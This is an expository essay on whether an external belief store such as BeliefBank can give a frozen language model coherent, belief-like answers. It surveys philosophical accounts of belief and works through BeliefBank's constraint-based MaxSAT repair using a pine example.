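# Whether an external belief memory can give a language-model system a systematic notion of belief without retraining

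## Language models, their contradictory answers and the idea of a belief store

A belief store is a lasting record, kept outside a language model, of sentences that a computer system treats as true or false. It is meant to address a problem with language models, which can contradict their answer to one question when answering another. Developers can train the model further to reduce these contradictions, or they can leave it unchanged and build a system around it that records its answers, resolves conflicts among them and supplies some of the revised answers to the model with the next question. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built a system of the second kind in *BeliefBank* and called it a first step towards language-model systems with "a systematic notion of belief".

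### What a language model holds, and where

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It produces whole sentences by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. If the text is a question, a likely continuation is an answer, and developers usually train the model further on questions paired with answers so that it answers more reliably.

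How a language model predicts words from text depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. During training, the model predicts missing words in an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely. Early models of the present type, from around 2018, had hundreds of millions of weights. In her doctoral thesis, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, Kassner (2025) worked with models of up to 11 billion weights, and by 2022 the largest models had more than 500 billion.

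A trained language model will complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France", although nobody entered that fact by hand. Its weights, the numbers set during training, must somehow carry the information. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for whatever a model can express from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without help from the prompt, although the weights produce falsehoods in the same way. Kassner describes this knowledge as diffuse, and therefore hard to interpret, control or maintain. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around language models, gives the example of a country's head of state. When a new one takes office, developers who want the weights to reflect the change must retrain or edit the model, and either may disturb something else the model does.

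Information can also reach the model through the context, the text that comes with the question. If that text includes a memo, the model can answer from it, even if nothing in its training mentioned the subject. Zhou and colleagues liken this to recognising a fact on a page rather than recalling it. The context can hold only a limited amount of text, long contexts take more computation to process, and models tend to make poorer use of material in the middle of a long one.

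Nothing in the context lasts either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook formula *f*(*p*) → *a*, in which the model *f* turns a prompt *p* into an answer *a*. Answering doesn't change the weights, so the model retains no trace of one prompt when it processes the next. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation because the software around the model copies the earlier turns into each new prompt without showing the user.

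A frozen model's weights do not change while the system runs, so *f* gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from any deliberate randomness in word choice. A system that uses a frozen model can still get better at answering, but only if something outside the model improves the prompts or corrects the answers, and a belief store can do both.

### The colour of oxygen

Kassner and colleagues print a short exchange, which they describe as real, with a question-answering model they do not name. The model answered "yes" when asked whether oxygen is colourless, then "blue" when asked what colour oxygen is. It answered "oxygen" when asked what gas plants produce, then "green" when asked the colour of the gas that plants produce.

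A charitable reader could defend "blue", since liquid oxygen is pale blue, but "green" is harder to defend. "Oxygen is colourless" and "the gas plants produce is green" contradict each other only when combined with the model's third answer, that the gas is oxygen. The word "plants" presumably made "green" a more likely answer, and a hurried person might guess the same if asked that question alone.

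Kassner's thesis also reports cruder errors. Two early models, ELMo and BERT, tended to complete both "birds can" and "birds cannot" with "fly". For some kinds of fact, the top-ranked completions of a statement and its negation overlapped by more than half. Putting "Talk?" before "Birds can" led to the completion "talk". When asked in French about locations, a multilingual version of BERT tended to answer with France or a French city.

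A model's answer therefore depends a good deal on how the question is worded, and one answer is weak evidence about the next. Kassner and colleagues have this in mind when they write that it can be hard to pin down what a model "believes". If each question is a fresh prompt, each answer comes from a separate run of *f*, and no step compares it with the others. All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the oxygen exchange dates from 2021. Measuring how coherent current models are would take many more than four questions about oxygen.

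### Truth, consistency and coherence

The oxygen answers contradict each other, and a belief store acts on those contradictions. Some of the answers are also wrong, but that is a separate problem, because a system can be wrong without contradicting itself.

A sentence is true if the world is as the sentence describes it. A set of sentences is consistent if they could all be true together. A set is coherent if it is consistent and its sentences also support one another, so that accepting some of them gives a reason to accept others.

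A set of beliefs can be consistent and coherent but mostly false. In an example from Kassner's thesis, a model accepts that a poodle is a bird and that birds have wings, and concludes that poodles have wings. These beliefs don't contradict each other, and the first two entail the third, but only the second is true. Beliefs can also be true, and therefore consistent, without being coherent. "Oxygen is colourless", "a poodle is a dog" and "Paris is the capital of France" are all true, but none of them supports the others.

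If a set of sentences contains a contradiction, at least one of them is false, and a program can establish this without consulting an outside source of facts. This is the main attraction of consistency for an engineer. However, the contradiction does not show which sentence is false. In the oxygen exchange, the system could restore consistency equally well by giving up "the gas plants produce is green" or "plants produce oxygen", but the second choice would leave in place the claim that plants produce a green gas. To choose sensibly, the system needs further information, such as how strongly the model favoured each answer or how many other accepted sentences depend on each one.

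Support from other sentences can also mislead. If a system has already accepted that poodles have wings, have feathers and lay eggs, the true sentence "a poodle is a dog" will conflict with its other beliefs.

"A poodle is a bird" and "a poodle is a dog" contradict each other only given the rule that nothing is both a bird and a dog, and the system has to get that rule from somewhere. Kassner distinguishes two tests. The first checks the model's answers against implications that people have written down. For example, if the model accepts that a poodle is a dog, it should accept that a poodle has a tail, whether or not it accepts that dogs have tails. The second, for what she calls self-consistency, checks the answers only against reasons the model has produced itself. A model that accepts both that a poodle is a bird and that it is a dog fails the first test if the human-written rules say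 that birds are not dogs, but it may pass the second.

### Keeping the answers

Each entry in a belief store is a sentence with a verdict attached, such as "a poodle is a dog" with the label "true" and a strength of 0.9. The term "stored belief" for such an entry leaves open whether it is a belief in the sense that people have beliefs. Kassner and colleagues preferred a belief store to changing the model's weights because further training needs expensive data and may harm performance on other tasks. Another advantage is that a person can read the English sentences in the store and delete entries.

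The paper sketches, as a plan for later work, how a store might help with the oxygen questions. The system would turn each question and answer into a statement and store it. When asked the colour of the gas plants produce, it would search the store for related statements and add them to the context, so that the model received the question along with "plants produce oxygen" and "oxygen is colourless". Given rules about which statements exclude each other, the system could also detect and remove contradictions. The experiments used simple sentences about animals and plants, with rules the researchers had prepared, so the system never had to work out that "the gas plants produce" was oxygen. A search for statements about oxygen would also have returned "oxygen is blue", unless a repair had already corrected it.

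Much of this resembles what language-model systems already do. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's database, and copies relevant passages into the context. A conversation log keeps what the user and the model wrote, in order, and the chatbot software feeds it back to the model. Both methods add text from outside the weights to the prompt, and the model processes a retrieved passage, an old remark and a stored belief alike as context.

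A document collection, a log and a belief store differ in what counts as a fault. A retrieval system can correctly return two conflicting reports from its collection, because other people wrote them and the system has taken no position. A log of the oxygen exchange should contain both "colourless" and "blue". But a belief store that marks both as true needs correcting, since its entries are supposed to be the system's own judgements. Similarly, Kassner and colleagues call their memory "reflective" because they build it from the model's outputs and then reason over it, whereas retrieval systems draw on external text.

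Few current memories are purely of one kind. Most belong to agents, which are language models with surrounding software that lets them act, for instance by running code or searching the web. Zhou and colleagues sort the contents of agent memory into the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, general knowledge, and facts about a particular user. The general knowledge is most commonly a collection of documents for retrieval, and the records of earlier runs are close to logs. Increasingly, agents also draw general lessons from their own past runs, and these lessons closely resemble entries in a belief store. A sentence retrieved from such a memory might therefore come from a manual, from something a user said last week, or from a conclusion the model drew after a failed attempt. Some designs store events, user profiles and knowledge of the world separately. In designs that do not,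 it is impossible to tell from the sentence alone whether the system accepted it or only stored it.

### McCarthy's advice taker

The idea that people could change a program's behaviour by adding sentences to a list, without changing the program itself, is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold statements in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. Some of these conclusions would be instructions, which the program would carry out. (McCarthy presented the paper at a symposium in November 1958, but Kassner and colleagues cite it as 1959, the date on his web page.)

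His worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The sixteen premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). One rule is that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Other rules allow walking between places at home and driving between places in the county. The program deduces from these that walking to the car and then driving would bring him to the airport. The last line of the deduction, do(go(desk, car, walking)), starts the first action.

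McCarthy's reasons for preferring statements to instructions also support using a belief store today. The order of statements matters less, so it is easy to add one later, and the person adding it needs to know little about the program's current state. Correcting a single fact in a model's weights, by contrast, requires knowing a lot about how the model already stores what it knows. McCarthy also saw that a program must never try to reason from everything it knows at once, because that would take too long, and he expected whatever intelligence it had to lie in the choice of premises. A system that can fit only a few stored sentences into a prompt must also choose which ones to include.

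McCarthy writes about what the program knows and does not use the word "belief". Kassner and colleagues later read the paper as a proposal to represent a program's beliefs, which is a natural interpretation. A larger difference between his proposal and a belief store is where the sentences come from. McCarthy's premises are statements that people have given the program or that it has deduced from them, and he describes no procedure for when two of them conflict. The sentences in a belief store are in ordinary English and come from a model that is often wrong, so conflict is normal.

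Whether such a store can give a frozen model a systematic notion of belief involves two questions. The first is whether the store can make the system's answers coherent, including its answers to new questions and after the evidence has changed. Experiments can partly answer this. The second is whether a system with coherent answers would thereby believe what is in its store. Kassner uses a simple test, by which an agent believes a statement if it acts as if the statement were true. She applies it by checking whether the model produces the statement or answers yes when asked, but she warns against taking such human terms too literally. By her test, the model in the transcript believed both that oxygen is colourless and that it is blue, which suggests that an account of belief has to include more than single answers can show.

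## What a system must do to count as having beliefs

Engineers such as Kassner usually count a model as believing a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked about it. This test is easy to run and works for any sentence, but most philosophical accounts of belief require much more. Depending on the account, the extra requirement concerns how a system behaves, what it contains, what its parts are for, or how it learns about the world. A belief store helps a system meet some of these requirements far more than others.

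### The yes-answer test

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so its "yes" comes in degrees. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use this to measure how strongly a model believes a sentence *p*. They start from the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that *p*?". That figure is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed", and because some of the probability goes to evasive replies. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(*p*), and all the ways of disagreeing, ds(*p*), and ignore the rest:

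cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

The result is a number from 0 to 1, the model's degree of belief in *p*, which philosophers call its credence. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.1 to other forms of agreement, 0.2 to disagreement and 0.1 to evasion. Its degree of belief is then 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

The formula does not require the degrees of belief in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. A model that agrees both that birds can fly and that they cannot will get a high degree of belief in each. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, since they consider coherence something a believer ought to achieve, not part of what it is to have a degree of belief. They also restrict the measure to what they call revealed belief, and it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

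The test has a further weakness even when the answers are honest. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that people can often answer "P? Yes or no?" correctly but cannot come up with P when the question is open, or act on it without a cue. He gives the example of the surnames of many people he knew at college. The oxygen model from 2021 showed a similar gap between its yes-or-no and open answers. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses a more serious case, in which someone sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. This person would pass the yes-answer test, but we would still hesitate to say that they simply believe what they say.

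### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's own account treats belief as a pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. If you believe there is beer in your fridge, you will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when you want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. These tendencies are behavioural. You will also tend to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a cognitive tendency, and to feel surprised if you open the fridge and find none, which Schwitzgebel calls phenomenal because it involves conscious experience. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. The more of them you have, and the more central they are to our ordinary picture of the belief, the more accurate it is to say that you have it.

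Failing to express a belief doesn't always mean lacking it. A man who doesn't want to share his beer may tell his guest there isn't any, even though he believes there is. Similarly, a chatbot that declines to discuss a subject because its developers trained it to may still have beliefs about it.

Other failures leave it unsettled whether someone has a belief. Schwitzgebel imagines Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. Her state isn't a middling degree of belief such as 0.6, because she is confident both when she agrees with the rule and when she breaks it. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes, and no "internal chalkboard" in her head where we could look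 it up.

A belief store is such a chalkboard, and a dispositionalist would judge the system by its behaviour rather than by reading the store. If the store contained the entry "oxygen is colourless", they would check whether the system also gives that answer to differently worded questions, concludes that a jar of oxygen looks empty, and doubts a student who reports that the gas in the jar is green. If the system does these things only when its search finds the entry, it is in much the same position as Ellen, and the strength of 0.9 beside the entry would be a poor description of what it believes.

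The phenomenal tendencies are a bigger obstacle. Schwitzgebel treats conscious experience as central to belief, and adding a store to a language model gives us no reason to think that the system feels surprise. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes a narrower dispositionalism that considers only behaviour. On that view, we have to check whether everything the system tends to do fits a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. This avoids the question of experience but requires the system to have desires too. We have little evidence of desires in a program that only answers questions, and more in an agent that pursues a task over many steps.

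### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett define belief by how well it explains behaviour. According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, gives a more exact version. Roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. To do so, the hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals, and its predictions must be accurate enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

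This definition excludes a falling apple, because gravitation explains the fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and better predicts what the apple would do in other conditions. Someone buying a coffee does meet the definition, because an explanation in terms of their cells would be enormously complicated and would predict little more than saying that they want coffee and believe the shop sells it.

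Lederman and Mahowald apply this to models that make up names. Suppose a model is asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and it writes about "Marion Starlight", meaning Robespierre. We can predict how it will answer further questions about Marion Starlight by assuming that it intends the name to refer to Robespierre. They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be right. Models would not need to be conscious or especially clever to have beliefs, which Lederman and Mahowald also attribute to rabbits and spiders.

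Interpretationism is the account most favourable to a belief store. Whether we say the oxygen model believes oxygen is colourless or blue, we mispredict one of its answers. A store that removed such conflicts would make the system easier to predict by attributing beliefs to it, which for an interpretationist would bring it closer to having them. But the improvement would have to extend beyond the answers the store has already repaired to questions nobody has asked yet.

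A store also makes part of the system easy to understand without talking about beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald quote a 1979 paper in which McCarthy defends ascribing beliefs to machines. He thought it most useful when we cannot see how the machine works, and legitimate but less useful for something as simple as a thermostat. If we could predict every answer by looking up an entry, "it believes that oxygen is colourless" would add little to "its store contains that sentence". In practice, the entry affects the answer only through a language model with perhaps billions of weights, so reading the entry is not enough to predict what the system will do.

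### Belief as a representation that does something

Representationalists think that believing something requires an internal representation of it. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel describes their position as the view that a person believes something when the right kind of content plays the right kind of causal role in their thinking. He objects that this view commits us to a detailed picture of how the mind works, which he considers cartoonish.

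This objection is much weaker against a belief store. We know the system contains separate, labeled sentences because its developers put them there. Their causal role remains open. A stored sentence that never affects an answer is a representation, but we wouldn't call it a belief. A representationalist would therefore trace an entry from the search that finds it to the context and then to the answer, and check whether the answer would have been different without it.

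Some philosophers require both internal representations and dispositions to act before they attribute beliefs to a system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for both in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they consider whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. By this standard, storing a sentence in an external memory is not enough for a system to believe it, and neither is giving sensible answers that do not depend on the stored sentence.

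### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a representation may affect a system's answers and still not be a belief. They first consider the opposing argument that models have beliefs because they know things, such as the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. They find this too hasty, because people can also learn from objects that carry information but know nothing, such as a dictionary or tracks in the snow that show which animals have passed. A model might be like these objects.

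They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective just because it is false, even if it is useful. Imagination is different: if I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, I haven't made a mistake.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on what the model is for.
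3. Pre-training, the word-prediction stage of training, gives a model only the goal of matching the text it learns from.
4. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model are therefore correct if they help it match the text, whether or not they are true. So they are not beliefs.

The argument still applies if the model has learned a detailed picture of the world because that picture helps it predict text. If a simpler but false picture led to better predictions, the model would be functioning correctly by using the false one.

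Most models that people use have had further training, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can give them beliefs. Human raters often score a model's answers, and developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes one of the goals of the model's internal states. A camera properly connected to the model might also make truth a goal, as might training on text that somebody chose because it was true, rather than text that merely happened to be true. Hofweber and colleagues are cautious about these claims because raters can only reward what they think is true, and a camera only shows how things look. They conclude that models of these kinds "might well have beliefs".

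The second step seems to me the weakest, or at least the one that needs most defence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to a related argument by pointing out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and yet we track the truth in at least some areas. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a pre-trained model tracks the truth too, because their concern is what its states are for, not what those states happen to do. But the comparison with evolution is still awkward for them. If human beliefs have truth as their standard even though evolution did not select for truth, the goal of the process that produced a system does not settle the standard for its states. Hofweber and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what would.

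Their argument also explains why coherence matters. We learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a pre-trained model learns from text that contains many. If its only goal is to match that text, its contradictory answers about oxygen may not be a failure. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model "arational", like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person who contradicts herself. But if a system aims at truth, a contradiction is a failure, because at least one of its beliefs must be false.

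The same applies to degrees of belief. The Brier score measures their inaccuracy by squaring each one's distance from the truth (1 if the sentence is true, 0 if it is false) and adding up the results. Suppose a system gives 0.8 to "oxygen is colourless" and 0.6 to its negation. It scores 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 if oxygen is colourless, and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 if it isn't. If the system had given 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, it would have scored 0.32 or 0.72, which is better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent even before it finds out what is true.

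### Whether a store could supply the standard

A frozen model may already have been trained for truthfulness, since "frozen" only means that its weights aren't being updated now. If so, a store doesn't need to supply the standard. The harder case is a purely pre-trained model with a store and a solver, a program that switches entries between true and false to reduce conflicts among them.

The argument in favour is that the store is meant to hold truths, so a false entry marked "true" is a fault even if it helps to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model can acquire this standard of truth from a camera or from text that people chose for its truth, and a store that developers designed to hold truths seems similar. The frozen model's internal states would not change, but the entries would be subject to the right standard, and the system relies on them when it answers.

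However, the solver works only towards consistency and never compares an entry with the world. If the model is confident that poodles are birds, the solver may well keep the belief that poodles have wings. It removes a false belief only when the model's confidence and the rules happen to favour the correct answer.

A false entry in a dictionary is a fault because dictionaries are supposed to be right, but this doesn't give the dictionary beliefs. The people who write and use the dictionary hold it to that standard. Someone could argue the same about a belief store. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about changes to a model's weights, which they describe as modifications from outside rather than the model's own response to reasons.

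I think the case against attributing beliefs to the system is stronger if the store contains only the model's own answers and the solver only makes them consistent. The case is weaker if the system also checks entries against observations or reliable sources and corrects false ones, because then an entry's truth affects whether the system keeps it. Even so, we would have to count the store and the solver as parts of the believer, which philosophers dispute in the debate over the extended mind.

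### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein avoid much of this argument by asking what a representation must do for it to be useful to call it a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. You can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true and see which bet they take, but a model can't collect the money. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside a model. They often use a probe, a small separate program that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to estimate whether the model represents the sentence as true.

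They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Otherwise it can't help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they tested probes that other researchers had trained. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself.

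Coherence requires the representation to be close to logically consistent, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and to cover combinations of sentences. If we can read off a belief about "Paris is in France" and another about "Proust was a French author", we should be able to read off one about both together. But a representation of whether most Westerners believe a sentence could also be fairly coherent, so coherence alone isn't enough to identify belief either.

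Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. There is weak evidence that the models studied so far do not meet this requirement. Researchers who looked for a pattern of activity that marks true sentences found different patterns for positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities.

The use requirement is that the model must rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If it recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper after researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

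All four criteria change when we apply them to a store. Accuracy becomes easy to check, because anyone can read the entries without a probe, but it explains less. If people have corrected the entries by hand, their accuracy doesn't show how well the system forms beliefs. Coherence among the entries is partly built in, because the solver enforces the rules it has, so it is more informative to check whether the system's answers are coherent too. Format is uniform by design, so an entry about cities looks just like an entry about poodles. Coverage can still vary, and a store with rules about animals and plants won't reconcile answers about tax law.

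Use becomes the most important criterion for a store. A representation inside the model is already part of the computation, even if the model doesn't use it as a marker of truth. An entry in a store does nothing until the system finds it and puts it in the context, and even then the model may ignore it. The umbrella experiment is much easier to carry out with a store, because we can change the entry from true to false and ask the question again. If the system still recommends the umbrella, either it never found the entry or the model answered from its parametric knowledge.

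Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what to require of beliefs over time, but they suggest that stability may matter more for models with persistent memory. A belief store is persistent memory, so we need to answer the question here.

### Evidence from the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a model on its own is not the kind of thing that could have beliefs. He compares it to an encyclopedia. We may say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but we don't mean it literally. Predicting which words are likely to come next is different from knowing that the resulting statement is true. For example, a model can predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though there is no fact to know in that case.

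This part of his argument is open to an objection from Millière and Buckner (2026). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model only predicts words because its developers first trained it to predict words. This inference ignores later training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Shanahan had considered later training but thought it made little difference, because the result was still a model of human text, only slightly skewed. Hofweber and colleagues think such training can determine whether a model has beliefs.

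Shanahan thinks a system has beliefs about the world, in the fullest sense, only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. A language model alone has no access to such evidence, but the larger system that contains it might, which makes that system at least a candidate for having beliefs. In his view, a simple question-answering program still fails this condition, because the software around the model only manages the conversation and gives the system no way to check anything.

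Shanahan then considers a system much closer to a belief store, one that regularly consults Wikipedia or another trustworthy source and uses model editing (changing the weights directly to alter particular facts) to keep its answers accurate. He accepts that there is a stronger case for treating this whole system as a believer, but still advises caution. When a person checks Wikipedia and learns that Burundi is south of Rwanda, she updates more than a model of which words follow which. She shares a world with other people who use language, and she can look for herself, ask them or argue with them.

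Shanahan is asking about the whole system, so as far as I can see, his argument depends on where a correction comes from, not on whether the system records it in the weights or in a store. A system whose store holds only the model's own answers, made consistent with one another, doesn't meet his condition. A system that revises its store after reading a reliable source comes closer, and one that can run an experiment and record the result comes closer still. None of these systems is a member of a community of speakers as a person is, and a better store won't satisfy someone who thinks such membership is essential to belief.

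### Five tests

These accounts disagree about whether a system with a store could really believe anything, but they agree surprisingly well on what to look at. Five tests cover most of what they agree on, and a system has a systematic notion of belief to the extent that it passes them. All five apply to the whole system's behavior, because its answers can be faulty even when the store has no faults.

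1. Same answer to paraphrases. A system that says the cup is to the right of the dog should also say that the dog is to the left of the cup. If its answer depends on the wording, we have learned about the wording and not about what it believes.

2. Acceptance of implications. The system should accept what follows from its beliefs, such as the poodle's tail, and reject what they rule out. This is the test a solver helps with most directly, but only where the system has the relevant rules.

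3. Stability over time. The system should give the same answer next week if it has learned nothing relevant in between. A frozen model largely manages this without help as long as the prompt stays the same. Adding a store can make things worse, because the entries in the context may change from one week to the next.

4. Response to evidence. When the system learns something relevant, its beliefs should change, and by a suitable amount. There are formal rules for this, though philosophers disagree about which of them rationality requires. An entry that can never change would be perfectly stable and would fail here.

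5. Effect on answers and actions. If we change a stored belief, the system should answer differently where that belief matters, and if it can act, it should act differently too. Someone who says it is raining and leaves the umbrella at home may have a reason, but if they do it every time, we start to doubt that they believe it is raining. A system that stores "the file is corrupted" and goes on using the file deserves the same doubt.

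## BeliefBank: recording a model's answers and repairing contradictions

In 2021 Kassner and colleagues were working with a question-answering model that answered yes when asked if a pine is a plant and also when asked if it is a vertebrate. They built a belief store called BeliefBank around it, mainly to make the model's answers consistent with each other's implications, using a solver to repair the stored answers and feedback to guide new ones.

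### Beliefs and constraints

The store records each answer as a triple (*s*, *l*, *w*) of a sentence, a label (T for true or F for false) and a weight from 0 to 1, such as ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9). The weight comes from the model's confidence in its answer. Labelling a sentence F means accepting its negation, so ("a poodle is a bird", F, 0.8) records the belief that a poodle is not a bird. There is no label for having no opinion.

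A constraint links the labels of two sentences and has a weight of its own:

("X is a dog".T → "X has a tail".T, 0.8)

The rule "X is a dog → X has a tail" carries a penalty of 0.8, which the system incurs if it accepts the first sentence but not the second. Because the penalty is finite, the system can still accept an exception, such as a dog that has lost its tail. X can be any animal or plant in the store, so one rule covers both poodles and beagles. But X must stand for the same thing on both sides of the arrow, so no constraint connects a sentence about poodles with one about swallows, and the solver in effect faces a separate problem for each animal or plant.

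If nothing can belong to both of two kinds, the system has a pair of rules, one in each direction:

("X is a bird".T → "X is a fish".F, 1.0)

("X is a fish".T → "X is a bird".F, 1.0)

The two constraints are logically equivalent, since a system violates either one exactly when it accepts that something is both a bird and a fish. Including both raises the penalty for this contradiction from 1.0 to 2.0.

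### The consistency score

To score a set of beliefs, BeliefBank's designers used a measure from Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. It compares two counts:

τ = (number of constraints whose condition the system accepts but whose conclusion it does not) / (number of constraints whose condition the system accepts)

The consistency score is 1 − τ. The denominator leaves out every rule whose condition the system rejects. A rule about dogs holds trivially for a pine, because a pine isn't a dog. Counting such cases as successes would give almost any system a high score.

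Li and colleagues showed how large the difference can be when they tested models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, so swapping the two shouldn't change the verdict. One model broke this rule in about 18% of all pairs, but it had found no contradiction in most of the pairs tested. When it did find one, it changed its verdict after the swap about 60% of the time.

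This measure is incomplete too, because it doesn't show how often the rules apply, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting both percentages. A system that accepts very few sentences has very few chances to violate a rule. The score also ignores the rules' weights, so violating a rule of weight 0.1 counts as much as violating one of weight 1.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

The solver could remove every contradiction by labelling every sentence false, because all the rules in BeliefBank start from something being true. That would throw away everything the model knew. The system therefore has to balance two aims, satisfying the constraints and keeping the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues did this by treating each answer as one more constraint, with the model's confidence as the penalty for overruling it. The solver looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

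cost = λ × (total confidence of the overruled answers) + (total weight of the violated constraints)

The factor λ (lambda) sets how much weight the solver gives the model's own answers relative to the rules. Raising it makes the solver less likely to change labels.

Finding the set of labels with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies every formula on a list. When no choice does, MaxSAT is the problem of finding the one that satisfies as many formulas as possible. In the weighted version, each formula has a weight, and the goal is to minimize the total weight of the unsatisfied formulas. A program can translate BeliefBank's contents into this form almost mechanically. An answer becomes a one-sentence formula such as "a poodle is a dog", with a weight of 0.9 (before scaling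 by λ). The rule about tails becomes "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog", with a weight of 0.8. This formula is false only if the poodle is a dog without a tail, which is the one case the rule forbids.

Three sentences allow only eight possible sets of labels. But by the end of the 2021 experiment, the store held nearly 150 sentences about each animal or plant, and 150 sentences allow more than 10⁴⁴ combinations. Kassner and colleagues used an existing solver called Z3. Such solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once instead of trying each one. They are guaranteed to find the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, so they will choose incorrect labels over correct ones if the incorrect ones have a lower penalty.

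### The pine as a worked example

The pine really occurred in the experiment, but the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the model accepts three sentences:

- "a pine is a tree", with confidence 0.95
- "a pine is a plant", with confidence 0.9
- "a pine is a vertebrate", with confidence 0.6

The rule that trees are plants has weight 1, as does each of the two rules that make plants and vertebrates mutually exclusive. With λ set to 1, the eight options have the following penalties, where "drop" means changing a label from true to false.

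| Option | Cost of overruling the model | Cost of violated rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drop "vertebrate" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop "plant" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Drop "tree" | 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.95 |
| Drop "plant" and "tree" | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Drop "tree" and "vertebrate" | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Drop "plant" and "vertebrate" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Drop all three | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |

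The solver drops "vertebrate", at a penalty of 0.6. Before the repair, the system accepted the conditions of all three rules and violated two of them, so τ was 2/3 and consistency was 1/3. Afterwards it accepts the conditions of only two rules (trees are plants, and plants are not vertebrates) and violates neither, so consistency is 1.

In this example the model was also least confident about the false answer. Suppose instead that it had accepted "vertebrate" with a confidence of 0.95. If the store held only "plant" and "vertebrate", the solver would drop "plant", because 0.9 is less than 0.95. With "tree" also in the store, dropping "plant" would mean either dropping "tree" too or breaking the rule that links them, for a total penalty of at least 1.85. The solver would therefore drop "vertebrate", for a penalty of only 0.95. Kassner and colleagues say that in the real case, too, giving up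 "plant" would have clashed with several other answers, including "tree", so the solver gave up "vertebrate".

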